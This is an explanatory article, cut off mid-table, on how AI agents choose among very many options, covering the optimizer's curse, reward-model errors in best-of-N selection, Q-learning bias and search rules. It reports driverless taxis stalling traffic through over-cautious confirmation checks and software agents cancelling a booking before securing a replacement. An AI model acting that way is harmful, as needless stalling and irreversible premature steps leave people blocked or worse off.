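# When AI agents should abstain or defer because they have too many options to evaluate

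## What counts as an action space too large to evaluate, and what can an agent do when it meets one?

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company, or a program that books flights. An action is one thing the agent could do at the moment of choice, such as buying a particular ticket. Real agents often have far more actions than they can work through before they must choose, whereas textbook accounts of rational choice begin with an agent that knows every action open to it, can work out where each would lead, and takes the best. An agent with too many actions can choose anyway on partial knowledge, shorten the list, leave the choice unmade, or pass it to someone else. Which of these is sensible depends on what has grown too large.

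The *option set* is the set of $n$ actions available to the agent at one decision. The *action space* is everything the agent could ever do, so each option set is a subset of it. The booking program's action space includes every ticket on every route, while its option set on a given afternoon might be 240 itineraries from Oslo to Lisbon. *Evaluation* is any process that estimates how good an option is, such as reading a fare's conditions, running a simulation, or asking a language model for a score. It always uses some resources and always has some error. The *default* is what happens if the agent does nothing. For the booking program, the default is that no ticket is bought and the fare may be higher tomorrow.

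In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon distinguished the options a person has from the options they actually consider. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists both among the parts a theory of choice needs, along with the possible outcomes, a pay-off for each outcome, and some information about which outcomes each option could lead to. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out the full calculation in any complex choice.

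Machine-learning researchers often use a simpler model, the contextual bandit. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the agent sees a context $x$ (say, a user's viewing history), picks one action $a$, and receives a noisy reward $R$. Ideally, the agent would know the average reward $r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, a]$ for every action, but each round yields a reward only for the action it took. With thousands or millions of actions, Aouali writes, standard algorithms run into computational intractability (the calculation takes too long) or statistical inefficiency (there are too few observations per action to tell good from bad). In both cases the agent can at least list its actions, which is not always possible.

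### Too many to list, to score, or to compare

Options usually become too many to list when each one is a combination of items. A streaming service that shows 10 films out of 100 has $\binom{100}{10}$ possible selections, about 17.3 trillion. If the order on the screen also matters, the count is multiplied by $10!$, to roughly $6.3 \times 10^{19}$. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), a paper on recommending several items at once, uses the ordered count, which is too large for every list to be tried even once. A computer that scored a million selections a second would need about 200 days for the unordered ones and two million years for the ordered ones.

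An agent may still be able to search a set of actions too large to list if the set has structure. The same paper treats the value of a slate (one such list of films) as the sum of its items' values, each weighted by the chance that the user picks that item, so the system learns values for items rather than slates. This shortcut ignores any lasting effect of films the user saw but did not pick, such as curiosity that leads to a click the next week.

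Even a small set of options can be impossible to evaluate fully if judging each one means looking far ahead. A chess player in the middle game has only a few dozen legal moves, but Simon estimated that sixteen further moves, eight by each side, allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. In two test positions, he managed by examining fewer than 100 continuations.

A list of options can fit on a few pages and still be too long to evaluate. Software agents built on language models act through tools, which are functions that search a calendar, send an email or move money. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 42 test environments with 3 to 29 tools each for *AGENTABSTAIN*, and they note that real deployments often connect an agent to dozens of systems with hundreds of endpoints (addresses at which a program can call a function). Suppose there are 300 endpoints, and the agent needs 20 seconds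 to check whether each one suits the task. Checking them all would take 100 minutes for a single step.

In general, if each evaluation uses $c$ units of an agent's budget $B$, the agent can score at most $B/c$ options, so a set of $n$ options is too large when $n > B/c$. A later deadline or a check that uses less of the budget can make the same 300 tools manageable. But an agent cannot test some tools without real effects, whatever its budget. Of the 541 tools in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, 176 change the state of the environment. An agent cannot try out a money transfer without transferring money unless it has a sandbox (an isolated copy where actions have no real effect).

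In other sets, the agent can score every option and still cannot tell which is best. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models questions with exactly one right answer among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 candidates, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and document ranking. Accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, across tasks and model families, and the decline persisted in an extension to 640 candidates. The three models in their main control test were small by current standards, but the decline also appeared in a strong closed model.

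The length of the prompt explains only part of this. Lin and colleagues padded prompts with up to 7,520 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text without changing the number of candidates. On HotpotQA, a question-answering set, the model Llama-3.1-8B stayed slightly above its starting accuracy of 86.5%, but on the medical set MIMIC, the padding lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points on average.

Large sets of options are hard to evaluate partly because the options are closer together in quality. If 5 options are spread evenly over a 100-point quality scale, neighbors are 25 points apart; with 1,000, they are about a tenth of a point apart. An evaluation accurate to within two points would rank the 5 correctly but misorder many of the 1,000. That alone does little harm, because an option mistaken for the best would be only slightly worse. Large errors do more harm, because the option with the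 top score is then often one whose score is too high. Errors also do harm when only one option is right and many wrong ones look plausible, as in a diagnosis.

### A purchasing agent with 1,000 suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer's software agent must place one irreversible order for a batch of valves. Once the order goes out, the company has to take the valves and pay. The supplier register lists 1,000 firms that sell them. The agent can read every firm's price and customer rating within seconds, but a serious check of one firm's certificates, delivery record and references takes ten minutes. The warehouse has enough valves for ten days and delivery takes nine, so the order must go out within 24 hours.

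This option set is easy to list but too large to score properly, because 24 hours allow 144 serious checks, about one firm in seven. The quick ratings cover all 1,000 firms, but they are rough and many of the top firms have similar ratings, so the agent cannot use them to compare those firms reliably. If the company wanted to split the order among ten suppliers, there would be about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible groups, too many even to list.

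Having too many options to evaluate is a more serious problem when the agent can't undo its choice. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contrasts a chatbot's mistake, which the user can read and discard, with an agent's mistake, which changes a record or triggers a payment before anyone has looked at it. An early wrong step also limits which corrections are possible later. A purchasing agent that could return the valves for a refund would have much less reason to hesitate over 1,000 suppliers, because it could order, inspect and try again.

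### What the agent can do, and who then holds the choice

| Response | In the purchasing case | Who settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Order from the firm with the best rating | The agent, on the estimates it has |
| Evaluate further | Spend more of the 24 hours on serious checks | The agent, later and with less time left |
| Shortlist | Keep the 20 best-rated firms and check only those | The agent or a person, among 20; the filter has already rejected 980 |
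| Ask a clarifying question | Ask whether early delivery matters more than price | A person settles that one point; the agent still picks the firm |
| Abstain | Place no order | Nobody; the default follows |
| Defer | Hand the order to the head of purchasing | A person or a more reliable system, which inherits the 1,000 firms |

An agent can use these responses in sequence. For example, it might shortlist 20 firms, spend 200 minutes checking them, and then defer with a recommendation. It needs a rule for when to move from one response to the next. The simplest rule is a threshold for how good or how reliable its best estimate has to be.

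Researchers use the word "abstain" in different ways, which makes their results awkward to compare. Liu and colleagues use it for refusing, asking for clarification and otherwise withholding a critical action, but only when the agent says openly that it is doing so, so silently stopping halfway does not count. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for work that people and agents share, an agent that declares it is abstaining triggers an escalation to a suitable person or group, so the abstention immediately becomes a deferral. The table uses the word more narrowly, for an agent that leaves the decision without an owner, whereas an agent that defers gives the decision a new owner. A deferral that nobody picks up still has the same effect as an abstention.

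Questions have the same weakness, which CHAP addresses with default answers. In one of its examples, a customer has two open orders but mentions canceling only one. The support agent sends a question with set answer options and a default that applies if no one replies within a time window. The default keeps the work moving, but whoever chose it has made the decision in advance for every case in which the person is too busy to reply.

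### Too many options, a harmful request, or a missing fact

Agents also stop for reasons unrelated to the number of options. A rough test is to imagine that the register lists only one, well-checked supplier. If the problem would disappear, it came from the size of the set. If the manager wants the agent to pay with a stolen card, the agent should still refuse, and if the manager forgot to state the quantity, it still cannot place a valid order.

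The boundary between having too many options and missing information is blurrier. After 144 checks, the purchasing agent still lacks information about 856 suppliers. It could check any one of them in ten minutes, but it can't check them all. If it were missing a quantity instead, one answer from the manager would fill the gap. A well-chosen question can also help when there are too many options. If the manager replies that only firms with a certain safety certificate are acceptable, that may rule out hundreds of suppliers at once.

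Current work on when agents should hold back concentrates on gaps of these other kinds. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian name three:

- A *specification gap* is a missing input. A request to "give Sarah a bonus" leaves open which Sarah, how much, and why, and the agent should ask for exactly those fields.
- A *verification gap* is a state of affairs that the agent cannot confirm, such as whether its last payment went through. It should run one limited check and hand over if that fails.
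- An *authority gap* is a binding or high-impact step that nobody has clearly approved. The agent should state the consequences and request approval.

Liu and colleagues test eight triggers: missing parameters, ambiguous instructions, conflicting constraints, high stakes, insufficient tools, tool failure, conflicting evidence, and risks that emerge midway. Neither list includes the number of options. A purchasing agent with a complete instruction, a confirmed stock level, and the manager's approval to buy from any registered firm would close all three gaps, but it could still choose poorly among 1,000 firms and place an irreversible order.

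### Doing nothing is also an action

Abstaining is safe for some machines but not for others. A cleaning robot that stops in the middle of a room does little harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a paper on penalizing AI systems for unwanted effects, contrasts this with a system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Such penalties compare what the agent did with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so they become misleading when doing nothing would be disastrous. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a car on a winding road would crash at any moment if the agent stopped steering, so an agent judged against that outcome isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

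A real case occurred in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power failure put traffic signals out across the city. Waymo describes how its driverless taxis responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The resulting delays added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

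The problem was that cars stood in the road while they waited for an answer. A car at a dark signal has only a few options, so the number of options was not the cause. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But when many cars asked at once, each waited longer. The company has since moved to give its vehicles information about outages so that they proceed more decisively.

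Obstruction can endanger people as well as delay them. On July 8, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about interference with emergency services. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, its public notice of the letter, describes vehicles that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. It also describes vehicles that drove straight into emergency scenes, so excessive caution explains at most some of the incidents.

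Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a formal relative of the default. They start from the course of events that unfolds if nobody deploys an agent, written $H^{\emptyset}$. A function $r^{*}_{\gamma}$ adds up its worth by the designer's true preferences, with later rewards counting for less. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected size of that sum:

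$$V^{\emptyset} = \mathbb{E}[r^{*}_{\gamma}(H^{\emptyset})]$$

An agent is detrimental if it does worse than the baseline, which is what would happen without the agent. Once an agent is at work, the baseline can differ from the default, which is what happens if the agent stops acting. With a driverless taxi, for example, the baseline is a street without the taxi, while the default is a street with the taxi stopped in the lane.

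Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in software. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, several models canceled first, then found no suitable replacement and reported that the rebooking had failed. If they had stopped before canceling, the traveler would still have had the original booking.

What happens when the purchasing agent abstains depends on whether someone else will notice and place the order. If a human buyer watches for missing orders and can place one the same afternoon, abstaining delays the order by an afternoon. But if the company has come to rely on the agent and nobody is watching, the valves run out on day ten and the production line stops.

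## Why does choosing the best-looking of many options mislead?

The quickest way for the purchasing agent to act is to order from the firm with the best rating. Even if firms' ratings are neither too high nor too low on average, the top rating will usually be too high, because a firm reaches the top of a list of 1,000 partly by being good and partly by having an error in its favor. This error tends to be larger when the list is longer. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The effect is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

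### Fair estimates, inflated winner

Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$, meaning the value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would give it, and $\hat v_i$ for the agent's estimate. The estimates are unbiased if $\mathbb{E}[\hat v_i \mid v_1,\dots,v_n] = v_i$ for every option. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, $i^*$. Let $b$ be the option that is truly best. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) compares the two:

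$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because $b$ is worth at least as much as the picked option, and the second because the picked option has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed option, which averages zero. The picked option's error, on the left, therefore averages at least zero, and it averages more than zero whenever errors sometimes give the wrong option the highest estimate.

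The average overestimate is easiest to calculate when all $n$ options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error, so the average overestimate is $\sigma m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Smith and Winkler give 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For 1,000 options, the average overestimate is 3.24 standard deviations.

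A common approximation, $m_n \approx \sqrt{2 \ln n}$, is too high, giving 3.72 for 1,000 options. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) subtracts $(\ln\ln n + \ln 4\pi)/(2\sqrt{2\ln n})$ from this, which lowers the figure to 3.12. Under both approximations the overestimate grows slowly, only about doubling between 10 options and 1,000.

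When many options are equally good, one that is rated accurately is unlikely to come top. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates the odds for ten bidders on the same item, and the same odds apply to ten equally good suppliers. A supplier whose rating is exactly right comes top only if the other nine are all underrated, which happens about once in 500 times.

### When some options really are better

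Real suppliers differ, so a high rating is partly deserved. Suppose true values are also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have standard deviation 1 too. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so it has standard deviation $\sqrt 2$. The highest of $n$ estimates averages $\sqrt 2\, m_n$. Because true values and errors vary equally, on average half of that estimate is the supplier's true value and half is error.

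| Options $n$ | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

If one unit is worth €10,000 on the valve order, the best-looking of ten firms appears about €22,000 better than an average firm but turns out to be €11,000 better. The best-looking of 1,000 firms appears €46,000 better but turns out to be €23,000 better. Considering 1,000 firms instead of ten therefore roughly doubles both the agent's gain and its overestimate of that gain, so a larger option set is not worse in itself.

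The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), writing that the decision may be sensible and the mistake is to take its estimated value at face value. This matters when the agent uses the estimate for anything besides ranking, such as deciding whether to place the order at all, how large to make it, or whether to leave the decision to the head of purchasing.

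Wider gaps between options reduce the expected disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, estimated with errors of standard deviation 1. Because of a bug, they reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 at $\Delta = 1$. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives 0.54, and 0.21 at $\Delta = 2$. At $\Delta = 1$, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, so an agent can usually pick the best option and still expect to be disappointed by about half a standard deviation.

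### Correcting the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a description of how good options of this kind usually are. If the prior is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$, and the error has variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[v_i \mid \hat v_i] = \mu + \lambda(\hat v_i - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma^2}$$

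This is called shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate toward the mean. In the table above, $\lambda$ is one half, and halving the winner's estimate gives its average true value in every row. The correction doesn't depend on $n$, so an option that scores 4.58 has the same average true value no matter how many options scored lower.

When all options have equally noisy estimates, shrinking the estimates toward the average lowers the top one but doesn't change the ranking. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option the agent should choose. Suppose suppliers' true ratings average 4.0 stars with a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual reviews vary around a supplier's true rating with a standard deviation of 1. A rating of 4.9 stars from four reviews shrinks to 4.24, while a rating of 4.6 stars from 100 reviews shrinks only to 4.54, so the agent should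 prefer the second supplier.

Ben-Haim objects that the agent has to get the prior from somewhere. A wrong prior also causes larger errors in large sets. If the agent in the table assumes $\lambda = 0.7$ when the truth is 0.5, it still overestimates the winner by 0.44 with ten options and by 0.92 with 1,000. But a large set also gives the agent a lot of data for estimating the prior. If 1,000 ratings have a variance of 2 and the agent knows that errors account for 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Gelman recommends hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the prior and the individual values together in this way.

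Aouali applies the idea to bandits with very many actions. In these models, actions depend on hidden common factors, such as product categories, so a reward for one action also shifts the estimates for related actions that the agent has rarely tried. One such method's advantage over its unstructured counterpart grew with the number of actions. But on datasets with up to a million actions, Aouali got better results from easily optimized objectives than from more sophisticated estimators.

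An agent without a usable prior can evaluate the winner a second time. If the second estimate is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first estimate's, it is not inflated, because the agent did not use it to pick the winner. A ten-minute check of the top-rated firm can provide this estimate if whoever does it doesn't use the same reviews. When no new data are available, the agent can split the old data and use one part to choose and the other to evaluate, though this leaves less data for choosing. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) compares such methods and proposes a formula that approximates the bias and subtracts it. In a test with a 40-asset portfolio and 100 observations, the uncorrected average made the portfolios look too good, and five-fold cross-validation (repeated splitting into fifths) made them look too bad. The formula's estimates were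 close enough to the true values to identify the best setting. Unlike cross-validation, the formula requires the agent to know the mathematical form of its decision rule.

### Shared errors

The calculations so far assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, where the analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst then picks an overestimated option. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears.

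More generally, if every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the overestimate for equally good options falls from $\sigma m_n$ to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_n$. With 1,000 options and $\rho = 0.75$, that is 1.62 standard deviations instead of 3.24. But the shared part of the error remains. If the agent priced all 1,000 bids with last year's steel price, its ranking may be unaffected while its estimate for the winner is badly wrong. Such errors average out over many decisions, but an agent placing one irreversible order can't rely on that.

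Averaging the scores of several evaluators does not remove an error they all make about a particular option. If an agent asks ten language models to score each supplier and takes the average, this reduces the errors peculiar to each model, but not a shared bias toward well-written certificates. Arbuzov computes an example with 20 equally good candidates, in which one judge overrates the winner by 2.09 log-odds. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce this error to 0.66. Ten judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges cannot reduce it below 0.89. Because the parameters are assumed rather than measured on a real panel, the example shows that correlated biases limit how much averaging can help, but not what the limit would be in practice.

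### When a larger set makes the choice worse

In all these examples, considering more options improved the choice, but that depends on the errors having thin tails, as normal errors do. Suppose instead that a few supplier records have a misplaced decimal point, so that a €480 valve is listed at €4.80. A list of ten firms probably contains no such record, but a list of 1,000 may well contain one, and that firm then ranks first whatever its quality.

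A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, with $P(X > x) = (x_{\min}/x)^\alpha$. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives in an appendix that the typical largest of $n$ Pareto draws grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$. If errors follow a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 3$, going from 10 options to 1,000 multiplies the typical largest error by about 4.6, compared with 2.1 for normal errors.

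A very high score can come from a very good option or from a very large error. If large errors are much more common than very good options, the score carries almost no information about quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when errors are independent of true value, options selected for ever higher scores end up no better than average if the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one. They also prove that the selected options get better without bound if the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit.

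*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how different scoring errors affect best-of-$N$ selection when true values have an upper limit. In best-of-$N$ selection, a language model writes $N$ answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With normal errors, the average quality of the pick keeps rising toward the maximum as $N$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it rises and then levels off above the average of a random pick. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to that average, usually after first improving.

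Even normal errors can spoil the choice if they are larger for bad options than for good ones. Suppose reliable suppliers' ratings average one point more than unreliable suppliers' ratings, but the unreliable firms' ratings are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. In a short list, the higher average wins. In a long one, the top places go to firms from the wider distribution. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover as

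$$n^\star = e^{(d/s)^2/2}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two average ratings and $s$ is the gap between the two standard deviations. With $d = 1$ and $s = 0.3$, that gives about 260. The formula relies on the $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ approximation, though, and with exact averages the best-looking firms of the two kinds draw level only at around 1,400 of each. A thousand suppliers could be safely below the crossover or well past it, depending on small differences in spread that the agent would struggle to measure.

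This reversal was uncommon but large where it occurred when Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers with scores in the top eighth were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in one task, writing code. The worst lost 17 percentage points of accuracy compared with taking a single answer at random. These results cover only sets of up to 32 answers. In the simulations, some heavy-tailed errors were still harmless at 512 options because the decline starts later, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest set tested.

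An agent has to compare high scores with known outcomes to learn whether they indicate good options, because the scores alone are a poor guide. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, and on ordinary text they looked approximately normal, but a Starling-7B model is among the six failures in Gui and colleagues' coding task. The spread of the top scores also predicted failures poorly across all 65 combinations.

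### One harmful option in 100,000

The most dangerous errors may be too rare to affect any average. Suppose each supplier has a probability $p$ of 1 in 100,000 of being a fraud that passes screening and also gets a higher score than every honest firm. If the set contains at least one such firm, the agent orders from it. The probability of that is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

which is about 0.1% for 100 suppliers, 1% for 1,000, 9.5% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000.

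The result rests on three assumptions, and it depends most on the assumption that the frauds score best. If they scored like everyone else, the agent's chance of picking one would be 1 in 100,000 however long the list. The assumption is plausible where harm and a high score have a common cause, as when a firm can offer an unbeatable price because it doesn't intend to deliver. The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same as the list grows, but the extra firms may come from less familiar sources and be riskier. Finally, it assumes that firms are independent. If one gang registers fifty fake suppliers at once, the frauds are concentrated in fewer lists, and the chance of picking a fraud is lower for the same $p$. Whatever the dependence, that chance is at most $np$, or 10% for 10,000 firms.

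Combined with the earlier table, this shows when a longer list is worse. Going from 100 firms to 10,000 raises the average true value of an honest winner by about €9,500, but it also raises the chance of fraud by 9.4 percentage points. If a fraudulent order leaves the company more than about €74,000 worse off than an order from an average firm, the longer list does worse than the shorter one on average.

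Tests on short lists would not reveal the problem. Gui and colleagues prove a bound of the same form: if two evaluations differ only in the true quality of the options they score in the top fraction $\delta$, the average quality of their picks from $n$ options differs by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of possible values. An evaluation that fails only in its top 1 in 100,000 scores is almost indistinguishable from a sound one at $n = 100$, and the difference can become large only as $n$ approaches 100,000.

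### Maximization bias in Q-learning

Some agents select the highest of many noisy estimates not once but at every step of their training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the agent takes the action, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$, it moves its estimate part of the way toward a target:

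$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. The target includes a maximum because the agent expects to take its best action next. But this maximum is taken over estimates, so it is too high on average. Each update toward the target carries the excess back to the previous state's estimate, and later updates carry it to earlier states. Reinforcement learning researchers call this overestimation maximization bias.

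*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) cites an early result for errors distributed uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $n$ actions, the Q-learning target is too high by up to $\gamma\epsilon\frac{n-1}{n+1}$, which is a third of $\gamma\epsilon$ for two actions and 98% for 80. This bound levels off as $n$ grows because these errors, unlike normally distributed ones, cannot exceed $\epsilon$.

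Overestimation changes an agent's choices only if some estimates are inflated more than others. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that the inflation is uneven enough to hurt performance. They trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari video games and compared its estimates with the rewards its strategy earned. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimation, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

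The remedy, double Q-learning, is a form of data splitting. The agent keeps two sets of estimates trained on different experiences, uses one to pick the best next action, and takes that action's value from the other. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version for neural networks, Double DQN, uses a delayed copy of the same network as the second set. The copy has many of the same errors, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained both sets of estimates instead of copying one. This reduced the overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

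An Atari controller offers at most 18 actions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, went up to 80 in a deliberately simple test. There is one state, and every action pays a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the true value of every action is 0. After 10,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs, the highest estimates were:

| Actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
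|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.6 | −27.4 |
| 40 | 32.8 | −40.2 |
| 60 | 36.7 | −48.9 |
| 80 | 39.6 | −53.5 |

Double Q-learning underestimated the true value by more than the method it was meant to fix overestimated it. Li and colleagues' explanation is that its two sets of estimates disagree more as the number of actions grows, so the second set may assign an abnormally low value to the action that the first set picked. Double Q-learning is also known to underestimate because the first set sometimes picks an action whose true value is below the maximum, but that can't happen here because all the actions are equal. In van Hasselt and colleagues' simulation of a single update with equally good actions, double Q-learning had no bias, which suggests that the underestimation builds up over repeated updates.

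No action in this test is a bad choice, so the table measures only how accurate the estimates are. That accuracy matters for an agent that can defer. If the agent compared its highest estimate with the value of deferring, ordinary Q-learning would make it act too often and double Q-learning would make it defer too often. Both errors would grow with the number of actions.

Other methods fall in between. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) keeps several sets of estimates, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then finds the maximum of those. In Li and colleagues' test, its estimate was too high by 4.5 with 20 actions and by 12.2 with 80. Their own method uses the first set of estimates to shortlist the best $K$ actions and the second set to choose among them. With $K = 1$ this is double Q-learning, and larger values of $K$ raise the estimate. With 80 actions, $K = 6$ gave −0.6, very close to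 the true value of 0, while $K = 4$ gave −14.9. With 20 actions, the best $K$ was 3. The experimenters could tell which $K$ was best because they knew the true value.

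## When should an agent stop evaluating options?

A longer list usually helps an agent that can score every option on it. But the purchasing agent can score all 1,000 firms only by their ratings. Each serious check takes ten minutes of its 24 hours, so it can't check them all and has to decide when to stop and choose. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this decision in four main ways, which differ mostly in how much the agent needs to know before it starts.

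### Taking the first option that is good enough

The least demanding rule is Simon's, later called *satisficing*. The agent sets an aspiration level, the lowest value it will accept, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. For example, a chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also mates. The aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If the search fails, the agent can also look for options it had not considered.

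Simon used the sale of a house to show what setting the level perfectly would require. Each day the seller sets the lowest offer they will accept. The best minimum for a given day equals the price the seller can expect to get by rejecting that day's offers and choosing the best minimums from then on. Calculating this requires the probabilities of all offers on all later days. Simon's realistic seller doesn't have them, so they start high, watch the offers and adjust. Simon thought that people generally don't know what searching costs them either, so they can't work out how persistent to be.

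A simple example shows how much an agent can lose by choosing its aspiration level badly. Suppose there are a million options with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each check reveals an option's exact value but subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. With aspiration level $a$, a fraction $1-a$ of the options qualify, so on average the agent makes $1/(1-a)$ checks and ends up with an option worth $(1+a)/2$.

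| Aspiration level | Average number of checks | Average value minus cost of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −1.01 |

Any level from 0.7 to 0.9 comes within 0.05 of the best result, so the agent doesn't need to know the exact optimum. But if it aims far too high, at 0.99, it loses twice as much to checking as it gains from the option it finds.

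### Fixing the number of checks in advance

*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) describes a buyer who collects a set number of price quotes and takes the lowest. The buyer should choose the number at which one more quote would cost as much as it saves on average. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted an average of $2,436 for the same Chevrolet, with a standard deviation of $42. If quotes are normally distributed, a second quote lowers the expected best price by about $24, a third by $12 and a fourth by $8. If each visit takes $10 worth of the buyer's time, the buyer should visit three dealers, regardless of how many there are in Chicago.

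In the example with values from 0 to 1, the best of $m$ options is worth $m/(m+1)$ on average, so one more check adds $1/((m+1)(m+2))$. After six checks, this gain is less than 0.02, and the agent stops with an average net result of 0.74. This is below 0.80 because the agent makes all six checks even if the first option is nearly perfect, and stops after six even if all were poor. A fixed sample makes sense when all the results arrive together, for instance if the purchasing agent emails its questions to several suppliers at once.

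### Deciding after each check

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, lets the agent decide after each check whether to make another. Auster and Che (2025) call his model the canonical framework for problems of this kind. The options are closed boxes. Opening box $i$ costs $c_i$ and reveals a reward $x_i$, and the agent finally keeps one of the rewards it has found or a fallback, which here is the default. The *reservation value* $z_i$ of a box is the value that would make an agent already holding it indifferent between stopping and opening the box. If delay has no cost of its own, it satisfies

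$$c_i = \mathbb{E}[\max(x_i - z_i,\, 0)]$$

The right-hand side is the average improvement over $z_i$ from opening the box. The optimal policy, which Weitzman calls Pandora's rule, is to keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation value and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average improvement is $(1-z)^2/2$. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives $z = 0.8$. Each check has a one-in-five chance of finding something better than 0.8, so with $n$ options the agent makes $(1-0.8^n)/0.2$ checks on average. It averages 4.5 checks and a net result of 0.79 with ten options, and 5.0 checks and 0.80 with either a hundred or a million. Once the agent has a few dozen options, it gains almost nothing from having more.

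For the valve order, suppose suppliers' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €10,000, as before, and a check costs €100. If the agent ignores the ratings, its reservation value is about €19,400 above the average firm's value. About one firm in 38 is that good, so the search takes 38 checks on average, or a little over six hours. The deadline doesn't change the rule, because a limit of 144 equally long checks works like a register of 144 firms. About 2% of the time, none of the 144 qualifies, and the agent orders from the best one it has checked.

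When the boxes differ, Pandora's rule can recommend a surprising order. Weitzman describes a research department choosing between two technologies, with an interest rate of 10% per period:

| | Alpha | Omega |
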